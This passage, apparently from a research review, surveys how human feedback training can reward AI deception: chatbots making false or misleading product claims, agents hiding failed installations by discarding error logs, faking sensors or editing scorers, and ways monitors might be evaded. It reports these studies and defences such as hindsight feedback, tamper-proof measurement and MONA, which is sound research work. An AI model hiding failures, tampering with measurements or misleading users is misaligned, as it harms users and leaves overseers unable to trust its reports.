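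The shop sometimes has no suitable product, and then even a perfect chatbot scores 0, so a utility of 0.18 is not as poor as it may look. Most of the improvement came from partial hindsight. Revealing everything added only 0.05 or 0.06.

PPO with immediate feedback produced significantly lower utility than DPO, and a wider gap between satisfaction and utility. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which stronger optimisation against a biased rating does more damage. With PPO, the chatbot could keep trying new replies and learn which claims the reward model scored highly, but with DPO it could learn only from recorded replies.

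In the fourth row, Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes in place of the 70-billion-parameter model. It was less accurate, and utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. This is the best direct evidence that a mediocre simulator is good enough. It also means that a developer wouldn't need a simulator stronger than the model in training, which matters when that model is the company's best. But the test covers only one task, and that task is easy to simulate because the simulator only has to predict correctly whether a product has a feature.

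The pattern also appeared with Llama-3-8B, and in two other settings where the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight raised utility. Training Llama-3-8B in the shop setting also affected its answers to unrelated questions. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, its accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback and was 58% after training with hindsight. Its accuracy on summaries fell from 58% to 51% with immediate feedback and was 60% with hindsight. Hindsight training mostly avoided the damage, and its gains over the original model were small.

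*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same shopping data and two other sets of test questions to study what it calls indifference to truth. RLHF made models markedly more indifferent. The paper's categories of bullshit include unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Paltering is harder to penalize with hindsight than a false claim about resolution, because a customer who learns that each statement was true may blame only themselves for the purchase.

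### Two hundred shoppers

All the customers so far were language models. Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people dealt with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and ten with one trained on partial hindsight.

Participants learned which feature the product had to have, and could then ask the chatbot about that feature, ask about the price, or decide whether to buy. The chatbot's answers were prepared in advance. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product had the required feature, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who regretted their decision.

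| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for anyone who trains on thumbs-up clicks, because people rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers better. Once people knew the outcome, ratings of the first chatbot dropped by more than a point, while ratings of the second hardly changed. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the second chatbot but showed no significant correlation for the first.

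The second chatbot's honesty also barely reduced immediate satisfaction, which was unexpected given the results from the simulated shop. The simulated customers' score of 0.97 corresponds to 4.94 out of 5, far above the 3.74 that people gave. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different models and training algorithms, but real shoppers may be harder to please with false claims than Llama-3.1-70B is.

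The differences in utility and in the second rating are both highly significant ($p = 4 \times 10^{-8}$), but this p-value probably overstates how much the study reveals about the two chatbots in general. The answers were prepared in advance, so the ten people in a group all chose from the same few messages. In effect, the study compares ten sets of messages from one chatbot with ten from the other. Hallucinations, meaning false statements about the products, fell from eight of the ten scenarios to none. An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

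The participants also had little at stake. They typically spent five minutes on the task, earned $1.10, and read on a screen whether an imaginary television was what they needed. People who had spent $1,400 of their own money might rate a misleading chatbot more harshly. They might also defend their purchase, which would make hindsight ratings less reliable.

### What a shop makes easy

The shop is an unusually favorable setting for hindsight. Every product comes from a table that the researchers wrote, which marks each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. The customer cares about one of the features and perhaps the price. The consequence that matters is a single fact, correct by construction, that arrives one step after the decision. The chatbot can only talk, and has no access to the table, the delivery or the message that reports the outcome. The experiments therefore show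 that hindsight removes the reward for false promises when the agent can't falsify the result. They don't test what an agent would do if it could hide a failure or stage a success.

Even in the shop, an outcome can hide a bad recommendation. In one of the paper's cases, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both have them, and the table doesn't specify whether C ($584) does. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly said that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought A, although B also had the racks and was cheaper.

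The second purchase scores $770/950 \approx 0.81$ on the researchers' measure, so it was a decent result. But the claim about A was false and cost the customer $180. A report on the dishwasher the customer bought would confirm that its racks adjust, but it wouldn't reveal that B existed and was cheaper. People usually see only the consequences of what they chose. An evaluator would need information about the other options to find out about B, and in many real decisions nobody has that information.

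The chatbots were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and both models date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models would presumably be better simulators, and Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models do. They point out that the simulator needs to be capable but doesn't need to share human values. But a more capable chatbot would also be better at finding the simulator's systematic errors, and no experiment has yet tested which effect grows faster.

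### Real consequences, days or weeks later

No independent replication of RLHS seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. The nearest follow-up with real users, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured ratings without training anything on them. Its browser extension prompts people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini when it ends. The extension shows them the conversation again and prompts them for a second rating if a related email later arrives in their Gmail, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. An email counts as related if it is on the same topic and has enough words in common with the conversation.

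Eight people used it for two weeks. The extension captured 182 of their conversations, and they rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, and the overall decline was just significant ($p = 0.045$). Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 cases and rose in 3, but this change was not significant, nor were the other three that the researchers tested. One marginal result out of five, from eight people, is weak evidence on its own, though its direction agrees with the shopping study.

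The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine but needed help from YouTube to finish it. But someone else raised their ratings of a conversation about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, so asking may itself have lowered some ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure actual outcomes, and they acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious once it is known.

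Personal advice is even harder to judge by its outcome. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people representative of the British population. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. Two to three weeks later, the advice had not improved their well-being. The 75% figure supports one premise of RLHS, that users act on what assistants tell them, so the consequences are real. But a developer might learn little from waiting, because many things affect a person's well-being over three weeks. If the average effect of a conversation is close to zero, telling good advice from bad would take an enormous number of ratings.

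One way round this is to collect several earlier signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains on predictions of several user behaviours at several later times instead of a single positive or negative reaction. If the model starts to exploit one of these behaviours, developers can identify which one and penalise the model for it. But they have to notice the exploitation first, and what users do next is only a proxy for whether they are better off.

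Most developers still rely mainly on judgements of single replies as they appear, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), a review of how alignment methods treat time. The review doesn't recommend replacing those judgements with one fixed idea of long-term welfare, because short-term comfort has value too. A reassuring reply can help someone through a bad evening, but a year of such replies can leave them less able to handle a conflict. In the formula for the hindsight value, the developer implicitly weighs short-term comfort against long-term welfare when choosing $N$ and $r$. The right choice is fairly obvious for a television with a missing feature, but two evaluators who had both seen everything that followed from advice about a marriage could still disagree about whether the advice was good.

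## Outcomes the agent can hide or stage

In the simulated shop, the chatbot couldn't affect the screen that showed whether a television had 8K. An agent that installs software has more control over what the evaluator sees, because it runs the commands that produce the log, which may be all the evaluator reads. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF teaches such an agent. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the computer, while the evaluator sees part and has to guess the rest.

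### What RLHF maximises when the evaluator has to guess

Let $\vec{s}$ be the full sequence of states in one task, and let $G(\vec{s})$ be its true return, the total reward the evaluator would give it if they saw everything. An observation function $\vec{O}$ maps the states to what the evaluator sees. Different sequences can produce the same observations. For example, the log is empty if the agent stops early, but also if an installation fails and the agent discards the error message. The evaluator's belief $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability they give to each sequence $\vec{s}'$ that could have produced the observations $\vec{o}$. They rate the log by the average return of those sequences, weighted by these probabilities.

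Standard RLHF interprets the ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited data, it ends up looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim P^{\pi}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}')\right]\Big]$$

instead of the true value $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim P^{\pi}}[G(\vec{s})]$. The outer average runs over what the agent really does, and the inner one over what the evaluator imagines it did.

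Let $\overline{E}^{+}$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent's work, counting zero whenever they don't, and $\overline{E}^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^{+} - \overline{E}^{-}.$$

An agent can raise its rating without doing better work, either by making the evaluator overestimate it more or by making them underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each case, comparing the agent with a reference policy, usually the one with the best true performance. Deceptive inflation means that the overestimation $\overline{E}^{+}$ and the rating $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than under the reference policy, so the agent gains from looking better than it is. Overjustification means that the underestimation $\overline{E}^{-}$ and the true performance $J$ are both lower, so the agent has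 given up some true performance to correct an unfairly low impression. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if RLHF selects a worse policy over the truly best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows almost directly from the equation, since a policy with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ must have a larger gap between $\overline{E}^{+}$ and $\overline{E}^{-}$. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

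### A failed installation and an empty log

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with a command that discards error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ points, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

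If the log confirms the driver and contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability $p_H$ that it conceals a failure, and otherwise that the agent simply stopped. An honest log of a failed installation is worth $1 - 5 = -4$ to them. The empty log is worth

$$(1 - p_H) \cdot 1 + p_H(-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

Hiding the failure pays as long as this is more than −4, which means as long as

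$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the agent benefits from hiding failures unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that an empty log conceals one. If the evaluator doesn't mind hidden failures as such ($r = 0$), the agent benefits unless the evaluator is completely certain. If the evaluator minds them a great deal ($r = 15$), a suspicion of 25% is enough to remove the benefit. Lang and colleagues also ran RLHF on this example with a simulated evaluator, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

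This might suggest that evaluators should just be very suspicious, but suspicion has its own cost. With $r = 1$, the paper's formulas give these values:

| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's plan | True value | Apparent value at $p_H = 0.5$ | Apparent value at $p_H = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
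| 10% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install and discard errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the suspicious evaluator correctly teaches the agent to try installing it and log any errors. When it installs only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but both evaluators teach it to try CUDA anyway. Under the trusting evaluator it discards the errors, and under the suspicious one it logs them, which earns a true reward 3.5 points lower than stopping. The second case is overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because stopping would look like a cover-up. No level of suspicion fixes this, because trying and discarding the errors always looks better than stopping. It leaves the same empty log when CUDA fails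 and occasionally produces a visible success.

An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem. If they knew that the agent always tries CUDA and discards the errors, they would know that an empty log meant failure. Lang and colleagues show that such an evaluator's ratings match the true value on average. But training keeps changing the policy, while a reward model still reflects the suspicions of the people who rated an earlier version of the agent.

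The example is deliberately small, but Williams and colleagues trained a ticket-booking assistant in much the same position. Its simulated users couldn't see error messages.

### Correcting for what the evaluator didn't see

Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm treats a rating of a log as a rating of what really happened. If the developer knew exactly what each log led the evaluator to believe, the algorithm could search for true returns that would have produced the ratings, given those beliefs.

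Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true returns up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and up to what they call the ambiguity, which can matter a great deal. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix that turns the returns of state sequences into the evaluator's expected return for each log, and let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the matrix that adds up rewards for individual states into returns. The ambiguity is

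$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma},$$

the set of changes to the returns that could come from some reward function and that average out to zero for every log. Such a change would leave every rating exactly as it was, so no amount of feedback could detect it.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors. The true return is 11 in both cases. But if the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, returns of 21 with the command and 1 without it would give the same average and the same ratings. An algorithm that inferred 21 and 1 would teach the agent to discard errors, even if it had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

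In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a mathematics library whose installer logs errors but prints nothing when it succeeds. A verbose option also logs success, but the log is long and the evaluator doesn't want to read it. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the long log, the true expected reward is 3 points for a quiet installation, 2.5 for a verbose one and 1 for skipping NumPy. With ordinary RLHF, the agent never learns to choose the quiet installation, because it produces either the same log as skipping or an error. If the evaluator is more than 30% confident that silence means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. Otherwise it learns to install NumPy verbosely.

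Modelling the evaluator's beliefs solves the problem here. Only one log has two possible explanations, and the ratings of the other logs already determine the value of skipping NumPy, so the algorithm can work out the value of a quiet success from the ambiguous log's rating.

Across four test settings, two for each example, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the feedback in that setting left the returns ambiguous. The evaluator was simulated and the algorithm had its exact beliefs, which no developer will have for a real person. However, the researchers prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. If there is, an unlucky choice among the returns that fit the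 feedback can lead to a policy even worse than ordinary RLHF's.

People also don't hold probabilities over every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a package works. Each feature $\omega$ has a worth $R(\omega)$. What happened in a trajectory $\xi$ and what the evaluator thinks of an observation $o$ then have similar formulas:

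$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_{\omega}(\xi)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_{\omega}(o)\, R(\omega).$$

Here $\lambda_{\omega}$ is how strongly the feature is really present and $\epsilon_{\omega}$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is. The two can differ because the evaluator saw too little, or because they saw everything but couldn't understand it, as with a long proof.

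Suppose an evaluator gives a log 10 when they are convinced that the package works and that the agent discarded no errors, and 7 when they think there is a 50% chance that it did discard errors. That chance lowers the score by 3, so being certain of it would have to lower the score by 6. If the agent discards errors on another run without the evaluator noticing, the evaluator will give it 10, but an algorithm with information about the command that discarded them can correct the score to 4.

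This only works if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true returns if every feature combination that occurs in a real trajectory lies in the span of the combinations the evaluator believes in after seeing various observations. If the evaluator never suspected from any log that the agent was discarding errors, their dislike of it would never affect a rating, and the algorithm couldn't learn it.

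Nobody has a list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of the evaluator can replace the true one, provided that it leaves no ambiguity of its own and that its features can be mapped linearly to the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, but the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments on it. An agent could also exploit logs whose effect on people the new model predicts wrongly.

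### When hiding information helps the user

An agent can leave a short log for reasons other than hiding misconduct. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps, though only the person knows those goals at the start. An action interferes with the person's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person strictly more information.

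Their first example is again a CUDA installation, on a machine where somebody has disabled logging. The installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which scores 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which scores 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant turns logging back on, the person can run the experiment only when CUDA works, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. The log determined the agent's score in the example from Lang and colleagues, but here it helps the person decide, and the assistant gains as much from a good decision as the person does.

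Even this assistant sometimes does best by interfering with what the person sees. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant knows which of ten CUDA versions are compatible with the person's other software, but the person doesn't. If the assistant can't tell them, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list of available ones, so that the person sees less of the list but makes a better choice.

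In another case, human error makes a short summary more useful than a full manual. A person chooses between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary only identifies the better option. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the values are closer together. Under that assumption, a person who reads the manual averages about 3.86 points, and one who reads the summary averages about 3.93. The gain is small and depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

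In the remaining case, an assistant wants to find out whether its user prefers machines optimised for graphics processors or for ordinary processors. Both available machines are optimised for ordinary processors, so the assistant makes one look optimised for graphics processors and watches which one the user picks. Most people would call this a trick, even though it helps the assistant choose well for the user later.

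Much of the need for interference disappears if the assistant and the person can talk. Emmons and colleagues prove that with unlimited communication in both directions, there is always a best solution in which the assistant hides nothing and the person can take what they see at face value. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to remain relevant in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. They suggest that assistants could disclose when they have filtered something and let users override it. Disclosure matters more to an evaluator than the amount of filtering, because a short log can come from either a helpful summary or a cover-up.

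In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the AI also shares the person's goals, and it can act, shut itself off, or wait for the person to approve the action. In one example, the AI has code that deletes files. It knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the person knows which version is running. If the AI always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it waits only with the newer code, and runs the older code without asking because a mismatch there does little harm, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that giving either side better information never lowers the best achievable payoff. But they also show that in some games, the AI's best strategy is to wait less often when the person is better informed. A developer who gives reviewers more information in the hope that the agent will consult them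 more could therefore make it consult them less.

### A wider view or a more trustworthy one

Adding another sensor, the obvious remedy for a missing observation, can fail if the agent manipulates several measurements at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AIs that do this to create the appearance of success. One of its datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. The programs measure the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the functions that report shine and print the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone.

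Extra sensors can still help, because an agent that fakes only some of them leaves evidence, such as pictures from two cameras that don't match. Suppose an agent that has failed its task can either admit this and score 0, or try to fake the picture from each camera, which works 70% of the time per camera. It scores 1 if every fake works and −2 otherwise. With one camera, the expected score from faking is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, which is better than admitting failure. With two cameras that the agent has to fake separately, both fakes work 49% of the time, and the expected score falls to $0.49 - 1.02 = -0.53$.

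This result depends on two details that are easy to get wrong. If both cameras send their pictures through the same recorder and the agent can replace the recorder's output, one fake covers both and is still worth 0.1, so the second camera adds a picture to stage without making faking less worthwhile. The evaluator also has to treat a mismatch between the pictures as a sign of tampering. If they give one mark for each good picture and average the marks, faking is worth 0.7 however many cameras there are.

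A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. When a program passes some tests and fails others, the cause is usually a bug. Roger and colleagues tested methods for telling real successes from faked ones, and none beat simple baselines on a dataset of programs and test results. At least some methods did on each of their other three datasets. But the researchers created the tampering themselves, and no agent had been trained to evade the detectors.

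A narrow view can be enough if the agent can't tamper with it. In the CUDA example, the evaluator only needs to know whether the agent attempted an installation that failed. If the operating system records this where the agent can't change it, the evaluator can tell which of the two explanations for an empty log is true. The agent then never gains by hiding a failure, and it gets its full point if it sensibly stopped after installing the driver. A status file that the agent can edit would show the evaluator more but wouldn't settle the question, because the agent could falsify it just as it could a written report. A real sensor can also fail if the agent controls what is in front of it, as in a gridworld experiment by Farquhar and colleagues where an agent blocks a camera with a box.

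*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a benchmark for agents that build machine learning models, distinguishes two ways to inflate a test score: altering the code that computes or reports it, and using the test data during training. In the second case, the score is computed correctly, but the model has already seen the answers. Scripted attacks of both kinds succeeded when the agent could change everything in its workspace. Each defence alone stopped only one kind, and combining defences stopped both.

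*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses two evaluators for each of its 38 tasks. One is a scorer in the agent's workspace, which the agent can read and in some settings edit. The other runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data the agent can't reach. The isolation is necessary because an agent that can edit one scorer in its workspace could edit a second one there too. *BenchShield* (2026) relies on evidence that the benchmark's own infrastructure records. Before a run, it traces the ways an agent could corrupt its score, and during the run it checks whether the agent used one. It detected reward hacking with 96% accuracy, but that figure doesn't separate missed hacks from false alarms.

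Developers can also train an agent against a monitor that sees more than the evaluator. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, the evaluator rates mainly the final outcome, while a second model reads the whole trajectory and looks for deception. A fixed verifier checks the second model's accusations. It rewards the monitor for correct ones, penalises it for false or missed ones, and lowers the agent's reward when it confirms deception. The agent therefore maximises

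$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V,$$

where $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the evaluator's rating, $V$ is the verifier's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that deception stops paying if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. In the CUDA example with $p_H = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, an empty log looks 2 points better than an honest record of failure, so the expected penalty for a hidden failure would have to be more than 2. The verifier can make some mistakes, provided that they are small enough not to make a false accusation score better than a true one.

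In tests on models with four to eight billion parameters, the method beat the best alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at completing search and shopping tasks without deception. It also worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. This is encouraging, because the monitor kept training as the agent changed, whereas the suspicions in the CUDA example were fixed. But the proof assumes that the monitor reads the true trajectory. An agent that could edit its own tool log could mislead both the monitor and the verifier.

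Even a sensor that no agent can corrupt only covers outcomes that somebody knows how to measure. Roger and colleagues think that robust, redundant measurements could be enough to supervise an AI that runs a power plant, where the likely frauds are concrete, such as buying electricity instead of generating it or hacking the meters. They are less hopeful about AI systems that do alignment research. If people can recognise good alignment research only once the whole problem is solved, a sensor has nothing to measure until then.

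## Why rewarding later results encourages plans to control them

Besides hiding a failure after it happens, an agent can use an early step to make sure a later one scores well. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward for each test the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the reward that follows it. If the agent happens to write easy tests, the reward for passing them will also reinforce writing easy tests, even though nobody rewarded that directly.

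Farquhar and colleagues propose breaking this connection. Under their method, the program's score no longer affects how the agent learns to write tests. Instead, an evaluator rates the tests by how useful they look. The method draws on two earlier proposals, one to have people approve of actions instead of outcomes and the other to supervise how a model works instead of only what it achieves.

### Approving of actions

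Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, had described the first idea in 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when a better one is available. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

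In exchange, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage when an agent is guided by ratings of its actions instead of by a goal. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would stop the agent from reaching the goal. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, then Arthur, the agent he rates, does careless work, and somebody soon notices.

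*Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) attributes the safety benefit to when the evaluator judges a plan. A plan to brainwash the evaluator scores well if the evaluator scores it after the brainwashing, but badly if the evaluator scores it beforehand, because people generally don't approve of being brainwashed. The essay also describes two unsolved problems. A capable agent considers far too many plans for people to judge, so a learned imitation of the evaluator has to judge most of them, and its verdicts may differ from the real person's. In addition, neither the person nor the imitation can assess a plan that relies on science unknown to them.

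### Supervising the process

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought, made a broader case for judging how work is done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Developers could either reward an AI business adviser for later profits, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a person with AI tools for examining them.

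Ought preferred the second approach because it can work on problems where outcomes take decades to arrive, such as the long-term effects of a policy, and because it gives the agent no outcome measure to game. But the essay also predicted strong pressure to train on outcomes, because a developer who cares about one metric can almost always improve it by training the whole system on that metric. That prediction still fits the field. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies solely on outcome rewards.

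The first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task came from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of school-level problems that each have a whole number as the answer. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. These are four of their results:

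| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on people's checks of each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods reached the correct answer almost equally often, but the model trained only on answers more often did so through bad reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct number of face masks. The difference in reasoning errors is less certain than it looks in the table. People checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed, so the first figure could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough.

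The reward model in the third row was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. Surprisingly, its scores agreed with people's judgements of the individual steps more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when users report being more satisfied after an assistant manipulates them.

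Later evidence supports the warning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work, but also became better at finding its first mistake. Their accuracy at finding that mistake rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on agent tasks, less than in mathematics. An agent can fail because it left something out or explored unproductively, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

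Uesato and colleagues also argue that supervising the process removes a reason to tamper. Their example is again an assistant that could gain by making its user easier to satisfy. If the user rates each action instead of their overall satisfaction, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. Their experiments couldn't test this argument, because a model solving school problems can't change the answer key. The argument also holds only if the training algorithm doesn't credit the earlier action with the user's later, more generous ratings.

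*VeriGate* (2026) points out that a learned model that scores each step can be biased, and an agent can exploit its errors, while outcome rewards are hard to hack when a trustworthy program checks the answer. The case for supervising the process is therefore strongest where no trustworthy check of the outcome exists.

### One step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". "Myopic" here means that training considers only the reward for the present step. At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

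$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $s_i$ is the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. MONA drops the sum and adds an approval term. It favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward, such as a point for completing a subtask. The second, $r^A$, is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This estimate lets the agent learn to prepare for later steps, which it would otherwise learn to ignore, but only in ways whose value the evaluator can see in advance. The developer cuts each recorded trajectory into single steps, adds $r^A$ to each step's reward, and runs the usual training algorithm on the steps.

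Suppose the agent that writes tests and then a program earns 0.1 for valid tests, plus the fraction of those tests that its program passes. Its program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set. Under the ordinary objective with $\gamma = 1$, the thorough tests are worth $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ and the easy ones $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$, so training favours easy tests. Under MONA, writing either set is worth 0.1, so training no longer favours easy tests, but it won't favour thorough ones unless the evaluator values thoroughness.

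Farquhar and colleagues state the general result in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. As in the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this requires a directed path through the thing to a reward, and the reward has to be one that counts for the present decision. Their theorem compares the two methods at the moment when the agent chooses $a_i$:

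- An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every state $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$.
- An agent under MONA has one over $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not over any later state or reward.

We can prove the first part by following the arrows in the diagram. An arrow runs from $a_i$ to $s_i$ because $s_i$ includes the action's immediate effect. Each state has one arrow to the next state and another to its own reward. A path therefore runs from $a_i$, through the states from $s_i$ to $s_j$, to the reward $r_j$ at any later step $j$.

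The ordinary objective includes $r_j$, so the agent can gain by influencing anything on the path. MONA leaves these arrows in place, since easy tests still make the program's score higher. But $r_j$ no longer counts as a reward for $a_i$, and no arrow leads from the later states or rewards to anything that does. The only paths that still end in a reward for $a_i$ are

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^I \quad\text{and}\quad a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^A.$$

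MONA leaves the second of these paths open. The agent can still gain by making its present action look better to the evaluator than it is, so MONA does nothing about sycophancy in a single reply. Developers can let the agent explain its action before the evaluator rates it, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes hacking within a single step more likely.

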